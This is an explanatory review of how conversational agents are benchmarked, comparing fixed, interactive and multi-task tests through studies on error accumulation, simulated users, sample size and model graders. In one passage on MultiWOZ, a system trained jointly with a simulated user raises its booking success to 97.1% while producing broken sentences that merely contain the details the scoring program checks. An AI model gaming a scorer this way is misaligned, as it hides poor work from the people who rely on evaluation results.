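# Dynamic and static benchmarks for conversational agents, and what multi-task conversations reveal

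## What static, dynamic and multi-task tests are

A conversational agent is a computer system that carries out requests over several exchanges with a user. Examples include ChatGPT, customer-service chatbots and voice assistants. Most agents today run on a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a given text. Companies and governments compare agents with benchmarks, which are standard tests that anyone can run on any system.

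Most benchmarks consist of separate questions that are the same for every system. People have longer conversations with agents, in which they drop a subject, return to it twenty messages later and change their minds in between. Several groups of researchers have therefore built tests that take the form of a conversation with the agent, and some of these tests include several tasks in one conversation. Researchers disagree about whether such tests show anything that the older kind misses, partly because they use the same words for different things.

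### Benchmarks and scores

A benchmark needs tasks, inputs, a scoring rule and a way to add up the scores. The task is the kind of work, such as solving algebra problems or summarising news articles. The inputs, or items, are the particular problems and articles. The scoring rule compares the agent's reply with the one the test's makers expected. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) represent a benchmark as a triple, D = (X, Y, S), in *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, where X is the prompts, Y is the expected outputs and S is the scoring function.

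The aggregate score is usually the share of items that the agent got right, so 150 correct replies out of 200 make 75%. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes between using this score to measure how well a system does on those 200 items and using it to estimate how well the system would do on the much larger stock of similar questions they represent. The estimate is less certain, because another 200 items might have been harder. One system can therefore clearly lead another on the test itself without clearly leading on questions of that type.

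A program can mark an algebra problem by matching the reply against the answer. Travel advice has no single right wording, and many tests use a second language model to mark such replies. *Best Practice* (2026) recommends checking a sample of these automatic marks against human judgements. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union.

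### What the model reads at each turn

A turn is one message from the user together with the agent's reply. Developers measure the length of text in tokens, the fragments of words that a model handles as units. OpenAI estimates that one token is about four characters, or three-quarters of an English word.

A language model keeps no memory between turns. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each request to a model as independent, so either the developer's software or OpenAI's servers must supply the earlier messages again with each new one. At the tenth turn, the model receives nine complete turns and one new message. If every user message is 50 tokens and every reply is 150, the input at turn k is 200(k − 1) + 50 tokens, which is 50 at the first turn, 1,850 at the tenth and 19,850 at the hundredth.

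The context window limits this growth. It is the maximum amount of text a model can process at once, including its reply. Anthropic's guide *Context windows* gives the window as a million tokens for its recent Claude models and 200,000 for the others. At 200 tokens a turn, a million tokens would last 5,000 turns. The model's interface rejects requests over the limit, unless the software around the model has already summarised or dropped older messages. The guide also warns that accuracy and recall decline as the token count grows. An agent may therefore do worse late in a conversation merely because it has more text to process.

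### Static tests and five meanings of "dynamic"

In a static benchmark, the questions and inputs are fixed in advance, and the agent's replies can't change them. Such a test can still contain a whole conversation if the user's side is scripted. *EgoBench* (2026), which tests agents that use software tools, has both static and dynamic modes. In its static mode, the agent receives all the requirements of a task at once. In its dynamic modes, the agent learns the requirements by talking with a simulated user, a program (usually a language model) that plays the user's part. In the harder dynamic mode, the simulated user may act impatient, bring up irrelevant details or end the conversation if the agent's replies are too long.

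EgoBench is dynamic in the sense that it reacts to the agent's replies. A scripted test fixes all the user messages before it starts, while an interactive test generates each one from the user's goal and the conversation so far. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) generates each message in three steps. A language model first identifies what the agent did and left out in its last reply. Fixed rules then choose the user's next move, such as correcting the agent or supplying a missing fact, and a language model writes the message.

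Other tests are dynamic because they generate new questions from a template. GSM-Symbolic, for example, has mathematical word problems with placeholders that software fills at random. *Encyclo-K* (2025) applies a similar idea to factual knowledge. Each question combines several statements, which the makers can swap in and out.

A renewed test changes between editions. The makers of LiveBench, for example, add questions every few months from recent sources such as the past year's mathematics competitions. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) also lists news outlets and new scientific papers among LiveBench's sources.

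On a platform called Dynabench, people try to write questions that a current model gets wrong, and the successful ones go into the test. In *LivingArena* (2026), one language model looks at another's results so far and writes a new test, which can follow up on a weakness in those results.

The last meaning is that the test chooses each question based on earlier answers. Computerised adaptive testing does this in examinations for people. Software updates its estimate of the candidate's ability and selects the most informative item from a pool of known difficulty. In *MACEval* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), one model questions another and makes the questions harder until the other fails. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) looks for items that a model passes about half the time, because items that are far too easy or far too hard hide differences between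 systems. An adaptive test reacts to replies, but often only to whether they were right, and each question could stand alone. "Interactive" is better reserved for tests in which the next message continues the conversation.

These meanings address different problems. Templates and renewal mainly address contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. The survey by Chen, Chen and colleagues is about contamination, so it defines a dynamic benchmark as a dataset D with a transformation T that produces a new version, Dₜ = Tₜ(D), at each time t. The formula does not include the agent's last reply. The survey does cover tests in which one model interviews another, but it classifies them as ways to generate new questions. TurnFlow's comparison with earlier tests has a column for whether the user or the environment responds to the tested model. A benchmark with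 new questions every week would not meet this criterion if it asked them from a script.

### Two separate properties

Tests can be fixed or interactive, and each kind includes some tests that mix tasks and some that don't. HumanEval, for example, a set of programming problems that OpenAI released in 2021, is fixed and has one task per prompt.

Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Task Interference*, kept the test fixed but included two tasks in it. They gave the model a prewritten history, for example six turns in which a user asks for the sentiment of film reviews, with the correct answers already filled in as the agent's replies. They then asked an algebra question. Moving from one task to another within a conversation is called a task switch. *Multimodal Task Interference* (2026) extends the design to models that handle images as well as text.

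TurnFlow is interactive but follows a single task, even as that task grows. In one of its 490 scenarios, a beginner wants help with a spreadsheet for tracking stock, then asks for barcode scanning, links to a payment system, synchronisation between shops, demand forecasts and, finally, a timeline of a couple of months. A good reply points out that the spreadsheet has become a large software project and that the timeline is unrealistic.

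*Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers the remaining combination. It tested voice agents with a simulated user who makes five requests and then, while the agent's tools are still working on them, adds a sixth, withdraws one or asks to hear one result first. The five requests are related because they serve one practical purpose, such as preparing for a journey. *Beyond Prompts* (Castillo-Bolado, Davidson and colleagues, 2024) introduced the LTM Benchmark, which instead mixes unrelated tasks.

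| | One task in the conversation | Two or more tasks in the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed: messages written in advance** | HumanEval: one programming problem per prompt | Gupta and colleagues: a ready-made history of film reviews, then an algebra question |
| **Interactive: messages depend on replies** | Chen and colleagues' TurnFlow: a spreadsheet project that keeps growing | He and colleagues' Joi-Bench-Task: five requests, one of which the user then changes |

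### A shopping list and a train

Suppose a user asks an agent to put two litres of milk and a bag of rice on a shopping list. The user then asks for trains from Paris to Lyon on Friday morning for two people, and the agent finds one at eight and one at ten. The user goes back to the list, adds eggs and removes the rice. Next, the user writes only "The later one, and make it three." Finally, the user asks what is on the list. By then the agent should have booked three seats on the ten o'clock train, and it should answer that the list has two litres of milk and the eggs.

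This is an example of interleaving, in which the messages of two unfinished tasks alternate, so each task breaks off and later resumes. To test the tasks separately, a tester would write two prompts. One would give the original list and the two changes, and ask for the resulting list. The other would ask for three seats on the ten o'clock train from Paris to Lyon on Friday.

Both versions require the agent to apply the changes to the list in the right order, but only the conversation requires it to work out which task each message belongs to. "Make it three" could refer to the milk, because the milk also had a quantity of two and the list was the last thing the user mentioned. The agent must also remember the two trains while the user is talking about eggs, and leave them out when it reads back the shopping list.

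In *Beyond Continuity*, Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026) tested one part of this skill directly. They joined the openings of unrelated conversations and had models judge, at each user message, whether the subject had changed and which earlier turns were still relevant. When the subject changed, the correct answer was that none were. In question-and-answer conversations, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with public weights, wrongly marked at least one earlier turn as relevant at 88% of the changes, and OpenAI's o3 did so at fewer than 1%. In casual chat, o3's error rate was 31%. Both models are now old, but separate prompts could not have revealed this error in any model, because they contain no earlier turns.

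A script can also fail in the train booking. "The later one" makes sense only if the agent has offered two trains, but a scripted user would send those words even if the agent had offered one train or asked which station the user preferred. The shopping messages do not depend on the agent's replies, so a script can deliver them without this problem.

The conversation differs from the separate prompts in three ways: another task interrupts, the details arrive piece by piece, and the model has more text to read. Any of these could lower the score. To find out which, a tester would have to run the shopping messages alone as a conversation, then run them again with filler as long as the train messages.

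### The claim under examination

Castillo-Bolado and colleagues found that language models generally do well on single tasks but struggle with the same tasks when they are interleaved. This is a version of the claim that multi-task conversations expose gaps that static tests miss. The performance gap is a system's score on a task alone minus its score on the same task in a conversation, so a system that scores 90% alone and 70% in conversation has a gap of 20 points.

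The claim runs two comparisons together, several tasks against one and a reacting test against a fixed one. The experiment by Gupta and colleagues belongs to the fixed kind and can still detect harm from a task switch. A gap that appears there is a reason to test mixed conversations, but it is no evidence that the user's side must be interactive. What the claim is worth depends on these questions:

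- Does mixing tasks lower scores by itself, or do longer texts and piecemeal requests account for the drop?
- Do simulated users behave enough like real ones for the results to hold outside the test?
- Does the order of the systems change, or do they all lose about the same amount?
- What does a changing test cost to build and run, and can anyone still compare its scores from one run or edition to the next?

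## The case for tests that react to the agent

People who build interactive tests argue that fixed tests can't show how an agent behaves in the conversations people actually have with it. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People use agents in long conversations, often with several aims.
2. A fixed test supplies a ready-made history, so the agent never meets the results of its own mistakes.
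3. Some abilities, such as asking a clarifying question or repairing an error, cannot appear unless the user can answer.
4. Fixed tests therefore leave out part of what matters.

The conclusion is modest because it is consistent with fixed tests measuring something useful, and it holds if even one of the two complaints about them is true. Only the phrase "several aims" connects it to multi-task testing, and an interactive test with a single task could address both complaints.

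### Long conversations with several aims

Test builders mostly assert this premise. Castillo-Bolado and colleagues, who built the LTM Benchmark, call chat the most common way to use language models. In *Hy-MultiTurn*, Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026) write that long conversations with chatbots and agents are now common. Neither gives figures for how long conversations are or how many aims people pursue in them.

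Ye and colleagues at Tencent and Peking University do have some indirect evidence. They studied faulty conversations with a large Chinese chatbot and identified six kinds of failure that depend on earlier turns, such as quoting a price that the user has since changed. They then checked 1,875 conversations from a pool they had already filtered for likely problems. They found a substantial fault in 1,354, and in 643 of those it was one of the six kinds. Most of the others were invented facts, tool failures, gaps in knowledge or problems with refusals. Nearly half of the faults in this sample depended on earlier turns. Because the pool was filtered, the sample can't show how common such faults are in ordinary use, and it doesn't show how often people pursue several aims at once.

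Fixed tests can also be long and change the subject, so a critic can accept the premise and still prefer them. Ye and colleagues' benchmark, for example, has 209 fixed conversations of 12 to 76 turns, padded with irrelevant messages. In one, the user mentions cat hair on the sofa and, dozens of turns later, asks for ten flowers that are easy to grow. A good answer leaves out lilies, which are toxic to cats. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best of 22 model configurations, met every requirement in only 41.1% of its responses. Ye and colleagues chose the conversations from 1,340 candidates partly for their difficulty, so this result doesn't measure how often models fail in everyday use. But it shows that a fixed test can expose failures that arise only in long conversations. The case for tests that react to the agent therefore has to rest on the other two premises.

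### How errors accumulate

Suppose an agent handles each turn correctly with probability 0.95, and its errors are independent and never repaired. The probability that all n turns go right is then 0.95ⁿ. For twenty turns this is about 0.36, so roughly two in three conversations contain an error, even though scoring each turn separately gives the agent 95%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearranged this formula to find the length at which success drops to a chosen level s. That length is ln(s)/ln(p), rounded up, where p is the probability of getting one step right. Success falls below one half at the 14th turn when p is 0.95 and at the 69th when p is 0.99. An agent can therefore go about five times as long before success falls below one half, even though a four-point gain looks small near the top of a turn-by-turn scale.

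Both assumptions matter a great deal. Suppose first that errors can be repaired, and that at each turn the agent or the user puts a standing error right with probability r. If e is the chance of a new error, the probability that the conversation is on track after n turns is

r/(r + e) + [e/(r + e)] × (1 − r − e)ⁿ.

With e at 0.05 and twenty turns, the result is 36% when r is zero, 56% when r is 0.05, 80% when r is 0.2 and 91% when r is 0.5. Even a modest ability to recover, with r at 0.2, removes most of the shortfall from 100%.

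If errors are not independent, a turn-by-turn score of 95% can correspond to any share of flawless twenty-turn conversations from 0% to 95%. The share is 0% if every conversation contains exactly one error, and 95% if one conversation in twenty goes wrong at every turn and the rest are perfect.

A fixed test can count the conversations in which every reply was right, and this requires no assumption about independence. Defenders of fixed tests can therefore argue that the objection is about how results are added up. But under this count, a single error makes the whole conversation a failure, and a fixed test with a ready-made history cannot measure r because the script continues after a wrong reply as though the agent had given the right one.

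*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested the formula pⁿ on nine models, most of them now old, using four kinds of task made of steps that depend on one another, such as keeping several account balances up to date. The formula fitted better than a straight line or a sudden drop in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Agents rarely recovered after a first error. Accuracy per step also fell from 0.58 in the first third of a long run to 0.44 in the last third, so treating p as constant is only an approximation.

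One result in the same study complicates the case for conversational tests. When Mittal put all the steps into a single prompt, success started lower than in the conversational version, but it fell at about the same rate as steps were added. On these tasks, the decline came from having many dependent steps, and a long single prompt could reveal it as well as a conversation could.

Researchers haven't settled whether an agent's error rate changes during a task. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed a constant failure rate for each minute that a human would need for the task. In 2026 Ord concluded that the rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) showed that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't settle the matter. If some tasks are harder than others, the long tasks that an agent still completes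 are mainly the easy ones, so the failure rate seems to fall even when it is constant within each task. Running the same task several times gives more information. When Zhao applied this method to data from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, one release suggested that failure rates rise within a task for five leading models. In a later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times.

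### The agent's own mistakes

Li, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Ditch the Gold Standard*, measured how much a ready-made conversation history inflates a system's score. They used recorded conversations in which one person asked about a passage of text and another answered. The usual test gives the system the recorded answers as its history. When the researchers instead gave each of four systems its own earlier answers, all four scores, which measure word overlap with the reference answers, fell. The best system dropped from 67.7 to 61.2, and the largest drop was from 64.9 to 49.6.

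However, the recorded questions stayed the same, and some stopped making sense. One conversation begins with a question about a band's first song, which the recorded answer names. A system that said it could not answer still received the follow-up "How did it fare?" Li and colleagues examined 100 conversations with the best system and found that 23% of the questions had become invalid in this or a similar way. These questions might explain part of the fall in scores. As a partial remedy, they used software to detect references like this "it" and insert the missing name. The best system's score rose only from 61.2 to 61.9, which suggests that these references were not the main cause. But the software missed more than a quarter of the invalid questions, so the test is incomplete.

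These systems predate today's large language models, which may be harmed less by their own earlier replies. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the design of Lost in Conversation, an experiment in which a simulated user reveals a request piece by piece. The researchers replayed the user's messages after replacing all the agent's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". Over 2,973 conversations with five models, the final score rose by an average of only 2.7 points out of 100.

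The small average may hide larger effects, because the replacement removes useful replies along with harmful ones. The same researchers replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone worse than the same request in a single message. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. This figure probably overstates the harm, because all 237 conversations had gone badly and each had about six chances to improve, so some would have improved by luck. The two results suggest that only a few earlier replies are harmful, but that those few do considerable harm.

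Testers can also plant mistakes in a fixed history. In another experiment from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked for a running total as new words arrived. They then falsified a chosen share of the earlier totals. The more false totals the history contained, the worse the models did at the hundredth turn, and this happened with larger models too. Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering did not get worse, even when every earlier total was false. For such models, a fixed history may hide little of the effect of earlier mistakes on later answers. *TurnWise* (2026) also weakens the case for tests that react to the agent. In one of its experiments, a weaker model wrote the earlier replies, which changed the scores but usually not the order of the models.

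In a live conversation, the agent's own mistakes determine how many errors the history contains, whereas a tester chooses that number when planting errors in a fixed history. A careful agent therefore works from a cleaner history than a careless one, which can widen the difference between them. Planted errors can show how sensitive a model is to mistakes, but not how many it will have to deal with in a live conversation.

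### Recorded bookings and live ones

Researchers had this dispute before large language models became common. Many tested booking systems on MultiWOZ, a collection of 10,438 written conversations about restaurants, trains, hotels and similar services. In the usual test, the user's messages came from these conversations.

Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?*, connected 16 systems to a simulated user that followed handwritten rules. The user pursued 1,000 different goals, and a system failed if it needed more than twenty turns. One system, TSCP, had a success rate of 45.3% on recorded conversations and 11.8% in live interaction. Another, DAMD, had rates of 60.4% and 48.5%. Errors could spread through a conversation. One system failed to register the price range the user wanted, chose its next steps from this faulty record, and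 got stuck while the user repeatedly asked for a postcode.

Besides adding live interaction, the new test scored whole conversations, whereas the older one scored each turn and supplied the agent with correct information from earlier turns. Some of the drop in scores therefore comes from errors accumulating across turns, and would have appeared if the recorded conversations had been scored more strictly.

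Takanobu and colleagues also varied the number of services, which they call domains, in each goal. If success in one domain didn't affect success in another, the success rate for two domains would be the square of the rate for one, and the rate for three would be the cube. The table compares these expected rates with the measured ones.

| Success rate | One domain | Two domains | Three domains |
|---|---|---|---|
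| Best system, measured | 87% | 78% | 69% |
| Best system, expected | – | 76% | 66% |
| DAMD, measured | 65% | 34% | 12% |
| DAMD, expected | – | 42% | 27% |

The best system's success rate fell no more than one would expect from having more to get right. DAMD's fell further, but it averaged 18.6 turns on three-domain tasks, so the 20-turn limit probably caused some of its failures. These figures are early evidence that mixing tasks does not cause every drop in a multi-task test. Success fell again when human users replaced the simulated one, from 40.4% to 14% in one system.

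Two years later, *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested three newer systems with its own simulated user, trained on the MultiWOZ recordings, and found that live interaction raised success rates.

| System | Recorded user | Simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| UBAR | 82.8% | 92.0% |
| PPTOD | 79.9% | 86.2% |
| MTTOD | 85.4% | 91.0% |

They attribute the lower scores to the recorded user, which ignores the agent's questions, like the scripted user in the train booking. In their example, the user wants an Indian restaurant. The original agent asked about price, and the user replied "Expensive would be great." If the system being tested asks about the area of town instead, also a sensible question, it gets the same reply.

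The two studies changed different things, which partly explains why they disagree. In Cheng and colleagues' recorded test, the systems already produced their own replies, and only the user's side was recorded. Takanobu and colleagues also removed the correct information from earlier turns. A correct history raises scores because it hides the consequences of errors, while a user who ignores the agent's questions lowers scores. A fixed test can have either bias or both, so its scores may be too high or too low.

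Another, less flattering explanation for the rise is that the simulated user had learned from the same recordings as the systems, so its messages resembled the text they were trained on. Cheng and colleagues then trained MTTOD and the simulated user together, rewarding successful bookings. Success reached 97.1%, but the language got worse. One reply gave a restaurant's postcode as "Cote is cb21uf", which is hardly a sentence but contains the details that the scoring program checks for.

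### Abilities that need an answer

The restaurant example also supports the third premise, because the system's question was useless without a user who could answer it. In *Dynamic benchmarking framework for LLM-based conversational data capture*, Aluffi, Zietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested how useful such questions are in a loan application. The agent had to fill in 20 fields, including income, date of birth, recent postcodes and the purpose of the loan. OpenAI's GPT-4o played both the agent and the user.

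The researchers gave the simulated user two profiles. The standard user answered clearly and completely. The ambiguous user gave vague answers, such as that the loan was "somewhere in the five-figure range", but gave the exact figure when the agent asked. The researchers also tested the agent with two sets of instructions. Under the baseline instructions, it could not ask follow-up questions and had to mark doubtful fields as unclear. Under the other set, it had to keep asking until no field was unclear. They ran each combination 20 times and counted a run as correct only if the whole form matched the user's details.

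| Correct runs | Follow-up questions forbidden | Follow-up questions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard user | 80% | 100% |
| Ambiguous user | 0% | 60% |

The improvement with the standard user is a difference of four runs. If the instructions made no difference, all four failures would still land in the baseline group about one time in nineteen. The improvement with the ambiguous user is far too large for chance, but the baseline agent's score of zero was almost inevitable. It was told to mark vague answers as unclear and did so for 55% of the fields, and a form with an unclear field can't be correct. The experiment therefore measures how much forbidding questions hurts performance, not how readily GPT-4o asks them when it has no instructions either way.

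Aluffi and colleagues cite the LTM Benchmark for the claim that multi-task scenarios expose gaps that static benchmarks miss. Their own experiment has one task and no static version for comparison, so it adds no evidence for that claim. It does support the narrower point that an agent's success can depend on the questions it asks.

A fixed test could measure part of this ability by presenting a vague request and giving credit for a sensible question, but it would not show whether the agent can use the answer. In the loan application, the agent that could ask left no field unclear with the ambiguous user, yet 8 of its 20 forms were still wrong, which a test that stopped at the question would have missed.

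The same issue arises when a model repairs an error. Rontogiannis, Peyrard and colleagues, in *Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks*, gave models 55 programming projects and had a second model, the interviewer, offer hints after each attempt. With GPT-4.1-mini as the interviewer, OpenAI's o4-mini rose from meeting 51% of the requirements to 59%. When GPT-4.1-mini was the model being tested, its score fell from 55% to 46%. A test that scored only first attempts would have put GPT-4.1-mini ahead and missed both changes.

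However, the hints were unusually good because the interviewer could read a reference solution. One hint named the function to call, the dataset to load and the file to put the code in. Improving after such a hint shows that a model can follow precise instructions, which is easier than recovering when the user knows only that something is wrong. The gains also depended on which model played the interviewer. When Rontogiannis and colleagues used the weaker GPT-4o-mini, most of the models gained very little.

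## The case for fixed tests, and for turning them into conversations

A fixed test gives every system the same input, so the choice of interviewer can't affect the result. Its defenders add that a program can check many of the answers exactly, that anyone can repeat the test, and that it can include thousands of questions. These advantages make it easier to tell whether one system is better than another.

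### Two defences of fixed test sets

By 2021, leading systems had matched or passed human scores on the best-known tests of language understanding, yet they still failed simple examples. Dynabench addressed this by collecting questions that current models get wrong. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) agreed that existing tests were flawed but argued that collecting a model's failures is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful benchmark. This method can remove whole skills from the test because the current model already has them, and it rewards new systems for being different from that model rather than better.

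Suppose a model fails 200 of 1,000 questions, and those 200 become the test. The model scores 0%. A second model also fails 200 of the 1,000, but its errors are unrelated to the first model's. It fails only about 40 of the selected questions and scores about 80%, although the two models are equally accurate on the original 1,000.

Bowman and Dahl wanted better fixed tests instead. The questions should cover the whole skill and have reliable answers, there should be enough of them to detect differences that matter, and the test should not favour socially biased systems. They believed no existing benchmark for a difficult, broad language task met all these criteria. The criteria also apply to interactive tests, although their objection to Dynabench does not, because interactive tests need not choose items by a model's failures. Including enough questions is especially hard when the conversations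 are long.

Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, defends fixed test sets because of their track record, while acknowledging the criticism that researchers tune their systems to them. According to *Position* (2025), which summarises the argument, the best evidence comes from image recognition. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the systems' accuracy changed but their ranking stayed the same. However, rankings are this stable only when all the systems were trained on the same data, which is not true of today's language models. Hardt also notes that rankings are much less stable on modern benchmarks with many tasks.

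Researchers at Hardt's institute, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, also found a theoretical problem with the Dynabench approach. They proved that progress can stall after a few rounds of training models and collecting questions that defeat them, as the institute reports in *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Like Bowman and Dahl's objection, this result concerns how a test gets new questions, not whether a user can reply.

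### How many questions a test needs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the uncertainty that comes from asking only a sample of the possible questions. If a system would get a share p of all such questions right, its score on n independent questions has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error is roughly how far a measured score typically lies from the true one. For a system with a true score of 70%, it is 8.0 percentage points on a test of 33 questions and 0.84 points on a test of 3,000. About 95% of measured scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true score, so this system would usually score between 54% and 86% on the small test and between 68.4% and 71.6% on the large one. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

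The formula assumes that the questions are independent. DROP, a reading test, has several questions about each passage, and a model that misreads a passage may get all of them wrong. When Miller took this into account for an Anthropic model, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Tripling the error has the same effect as discarding eight-ninths of the questions. Tasks that share a conversation can be related in the same way, because one confusion may make a model fail them all. So 33 tests in one conversation may give less information than 33 separate ones.

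Typical evaluations report standard errors that are 40% to 60% too small, according to a finding by Messing cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). Bowyer and colleagues, cited in *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), also caution that standard formulas for error bars can mislead on small tests, even those with a few hundred items.

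Large fixed tests have limits as well. Bowman and Dahl estimate that a few thousand questions can detect a rise in accuracy from 80% to 81%, but that detecting a rise from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. By their optimistic estimate, 500,000 questions with ten human labels each would cost over a million dollars. The advantage of asking many questions therefore shrinks as systems approach a perfect score, unless the questions get harder.

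Running a small test several times helps only up to a point. Repetition averages out the variation in a model's answers to the same question, but not the luck of which questions the test contains. In Miller's example of a 198-question test, a single run can reliably detect a difference of 13.2 points between two systems, and ten runs can detect a difference of 7.5 points. A test with about 1,000 questions could detect a difference of 3 points if the answers did not vary at all between runs.

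Repeating an interactive test also averages out variation in what the simulated user writes. *VitaBench* (2025), an interactive test of agents that use software tools, used 32 trial runs to find how many it needed for stable scores, and settled on four.

### Giving both systems the same questions

Suppose one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's. The second student may simply have had an easier exam. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses this example to explain paired comparison, in which two systems answer the same questions and the analyst looks at the difference on each one. The variance of the difference between scores A and B is

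Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when the systems tend to do badly on the same questions, and this reduces the uncertainty about the difference between their scores. If the systems answer different questions, the covariance is zero.

Suppose system A gets 280 of 400 questions right (70%) and system B gets 300 (75%). If each system answered a different set of 400 questions, the standard error of the difference is 3.2 points, so a 5-point lead could easily be luck. Now suppose they answered the same 400 questions. Both were right on 250 and both wrong on 70, only A was right on 30, and only B was right on 50. The standard error falls to 2.2 points. The comparison now depends only on the 80 questions that one system got right and the other got wrong. If the systems were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 50 to 30 would happen by chance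 only about 3% of the time.

Wang estimated that, on the 164 problems in HumanEval, a difference between models that solve about half of them must reach 11 points to be statistically significant without pairing, and 8 points with it. Averaging repeated answers as well lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

Even with pairing, six systems form 15 pairs to compare, so the systems in one pair may appear to differ by luck. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 shared questions and found that claims about their order held up only after the analysis accounted for both the pairing and the number of comparisons.

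An interactive test keeps part of this benefit, because two agents can start with the same goal, and a difficult goal will tend to be difficult for both. After their first replies, however, the simulated user may write different messages to each. One agent may get a clear correction and the other a vague one, which adds variation that they don't share.

The choice of simulated user can also change every score. In *UserProxyBench* (2026), the average score of an unchanged GPT-5.5 agent ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 depending only on the simulated user. Researchers can still compare two agents by testing both with the same simulated user, but the result may hold only for that user.

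Giving every model the same questions isn't always the most efficient choice, however. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) selects questions for each model from a fixed pool according to how informative they are, and its estimates varied less than those of the other methods tested. The method relies on existing estimates of how difficult each question is, and no such estimate exists for a message that a simulated user has just written.

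### Answers that a program can check

An exact check gives the same mark every time. A language model that grades replies is less dependable, and Li and Shi (2026), in *Never Stop Thinking*, found how misleading its marks can be. They tested whether voice agents do better when they can reason while listening and speaking. Part of their test, ReactiveBench, is 120 conversations such as interviews and negotiations. They ran seven versions of a small model, Qwen3-8B, with this reasoning on and off, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash rate the transcripts for qualities such as coherence and naturalness. All seven versions got higher ratings with reasoning, by up to 8.4%, and five of the gains were statistically significant.

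Li and Shi then had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet rate the same transcripts, and all seven versions got lower ratings with reasoning. The two graders' rankings of the models had a correlation of only 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They also had Gemini rate the transcripts without the written reasoning, which a listener would never hear. Six of the seven versions then did slightly worse with reasoning on than off, so most of the apparent advantage of reasoning had come from letting Gemini see it.

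Their remedy was a list of 688 yes-or-no requirements, such as stating an algorithm's running time correctly. A Claude model wrote the list from the scenarios before seeing any agent's replies. By this measure, the original Qwen model improved slightly with reasoning and the six versions with extra training got worse. Two models from different companies still did the marking, but they answered much narrower questions and agreed on 87.9% of the marks. One of these markers was also a Claude model, as was the second grader in the earlier comparison, so the checklist may still favour one company's style.

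Li and Shi draw a lesson for interactive agents, but the user's messages in these 120 conversations were scripted. Fixed tests therefore also have the grading problem whenever replies have no single right wording. An interactive test can avoid it if the conversation ends in something checkable, like the form in Aluffi and colleagues' loan application. Li and Shi's result is a strong reason to prefer checkable answers, but it doesn't favor scripted users over interactive ones.

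### Building a conversation around a fixed task

A tester can turn a task from a fixed benchmark into a conversation by spreading its details over several messages, and still check the final answer with the benchmark's original scoring. Lost in Conversation did this with a simulated user. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a newer example, SWE-DIVE, which turns programming benchmarks into conversations with a simulated user who responds to the agent's replies and code changes.

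This approach is well suited to measuring the performance gap because the tester can compare each task alone with the same task in conversation. Differences in difficulty between tasks then largely cancel out, which they would not do if the tester compared an ordinary mathematics benchmark with an unrelated set of conversations.

Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, went further and removed the simulated user. They mainly study what happens when one model takes over another's unfinished work, but they also ran an experiment on 535 tasks from Lost in Conversation. Each task came in 3 to 12 pieces, which they sent one per turn, word for word and in a fixed order, whatever the agent replied. The last message also asked for the answer in a set format, and they scored only the reply to that message. They left out the summarisation tasks because the official scoring used a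 language model.

The scores below are for models that handled the whole conversation themselves. The first four rows show the percentage of correct answers, and the last shows word overlap with reference descriptions.

| Task | Number of tasks | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 100 | 65.0 | 92.0 | 85.0 | 95.0 |
| Database queries | 107 | 51.4 | 72.0 | 65.4 | 61.7 |
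| Calling software functions | 105 | 57.1 | 70.5 | 73.3 | 79.0 |
| Mathematics | 103 | 90.3 | 94.2 | 92.2 | 94.2 |
| Describing a table in words | 120 | 46.5 | 55.6 | 33.4 | 49.9 |

Opus leads Haiku by 27 points in programming, almost five times the unpaired standard error of 5.5 points. Luna, the cheaper GPT model, leads Sol by 3.7 points on database queries, but the standard error there is 6.6 points. This lead could easily be noise, even though the tasks had fixed messages and exact checks.

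The fixed schedule let Ganz and colleagues change the model partway through without changing the user's messages. When Opus took over from Haiku, the final score recovered 86% of the difference between the two models. When Haiku took over from Opus, the final score recovered only 31%. A simulated user might have written different messages in the two cases, which could have caused part of this contrast. The fixed schedule rules that out, although the models' replies could still vary between runs.

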